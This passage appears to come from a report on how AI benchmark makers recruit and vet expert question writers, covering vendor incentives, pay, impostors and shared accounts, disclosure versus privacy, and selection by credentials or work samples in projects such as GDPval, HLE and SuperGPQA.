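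Blocking copy and paste, as SQuAD did, stops only people who are unwilling to retype a text. Programs that detect machine-written text work poorly on short multiple-choice questions because they have few words to analyze. It is more useful to ask for evidence that a person who did the work will already have, such as notes, a source or earlier drafts, although a model can now invent plausible notes. A filter like HLE's, which rejects questions that models answer correctly, keeps out model-written questions that are easy for models, but not those with wrong answer keys.

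### False claims and borrowed accounts

Many AI developers hire specialists through companies such as Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI. *Xpertbench* recruited some of its experts through vendors, and Patwardhan and colleagues thank vendor partners for their help with GDPval. When a vendor does the recruiting, the researchers may see only a short profile of each expert and have to rely on the vendor to have checked it. A vendor paid for each expert it supplies has a reason to be lenient.

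Higher pay attracts specialists, but it also gives people more reason to lie about their expertise. *ExpertQA* participants earned $15 an hour, about the same as the crowd workers in the trial by Nangia and colleagues. GPQA's specialists averaged nearly $100 an hour, more than six times as much. At $15 an hour, people have less reason to pretend, but many real specialists in rich countries would not apply.

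OpenAI's checks for GDPval each address a different kind of false claim. A background check can show that an applicant never worked for the bank on the résumé. A video interview makes it harder for a stranger to apply under a real banker's name, and an interviewer who knows banking can ask questions that an impostor would struggle to answer. Neither check stops a real banker from passing the interview and then giving the account to someone cheaper. To catch that, researchers have to keep checking after hiring, for example by calling occasionally about recent work or comparing new submissions with the original sample.

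Patwardhan and colleagues selected fewer than one in ten applicants for GDPval. Many of the others may have been truthful people who had too little experience or did poorly on a quiz, so the low acceptance rate does not measure dishonesty.

### What papers disclose

Readers can judge recruitment only if researchers describe it. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2020), Geiger and colleagues examined papers that used human-labelled Twitter posts to train classifiers. They found that the papers varied widely in how much they reported about the labelling, such as who the labellers were, what qualifications and training they had, and whether several people had labelled the same posts independently. The study covered labels for training data, so it does not show how often benchmark makers describe their question writers.

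Acharya and colleagues describe how they created NuclearQA, but they do not say how many experts wrote the questions, what degrees those experts held or how the laboratory chose them. The claim that experts wrote the questions is believable, because a national laboratory employs many nuclear scientists. Still, a reader cannot tell whether two people or ten wrote the 100 questions, and with only two, one person's habits could shape the whole test.

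*PhysicianBench* has a short table that identifies each reviewer by code number and lists their department and years of experience. Experience ranges from five to 12 years, with a median of six, and readers can see that most reviewers were internists. The table would be even more useful if it showed which reviewer handled which task.

Privacy is the main argument against disclosing more. *ClinConsensus* reports physicians' ranks but withholds the identifiers that link individuals to their work. OpenAI removed details from GDPval's published tasks that could have identified the people who wrote them. Professionals may refuse to take part if an employer or a patient could recognize a case, and some would not want their names on a question that turned out to be wrong. Replacing names with code numbers avoids most of this problem, but in a very small field, a person's subfield and years of experience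 may be enough to identify them.

### Credentials and work samples

Choosing people by credential takes less of the researchers' time than training and grading them. Reading a diploma takes minutes, while experts in the trial by Nangia and colleagues spent about half an hour grading each worker in each round. The researchers also paid each worker who reached the final round about $120 for six to seven hours of training. That cost is small per question if each worker writes hundreds, but it would be hard to justify for a specialist who will contribute only two.

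The *SuperGPQA* team at first let students find the textbooks and websites that the questions would come from. Experts kept judging the resulting questions too easy or unreliable, and the team wrote off a significant part of its early budget. After that, only experts could choose sources. This suggests that more advanced training helped, even compared with students at some of China's best universities. However, this is one project's account, and the team did not randomly assign the same job to both groups.

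Some of the experts then made mistakes of their own by trusting wrong answers on exercise websites, and correcting the errors took a lot of time and money. The team asked experts to attach a screenshot of the source to every question, which made reviewing much faster. A reviewer can use the screenshot to check a question without knowing whether a professor or a student submitted it.

Work samples have a different weakness because someone has to grade them. In the trial by Nangia and colleagues, crowd workers were less reliable graders than experts. A team that wants nuclear scientists and has none on its staff cannot tell a good sample question from a plausible bad one. It has to choose at least its first experts by credential or recommendation, who can then grade everyone else's samples.

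OpenAI similarly chose GDPval's task writers by their credentials and its reviewers by the quality of the tasks they had written. Its researchers read all the early tasks, promoted the best writers to reviewers, and trained the best reviewers to find and promote more. HLE's organizers also picked their second-round reviewers from people who had written careful reviews in the first round. Promoting people this way rewards work that the organizers have seen. It can also make a benchmark narrower over time, since reviewers are likely to promote people who share their idea of a good question.

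A question writer's credentials matter least when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI accepts a problem into its collection of unsolved problems only if a computer can verify a proposed solution. A mathematician with no university post could propose such a problem. An editor would still have to judge whether it was worth solving, but nobody would have to rely on the proposer to know whether a solution was right.
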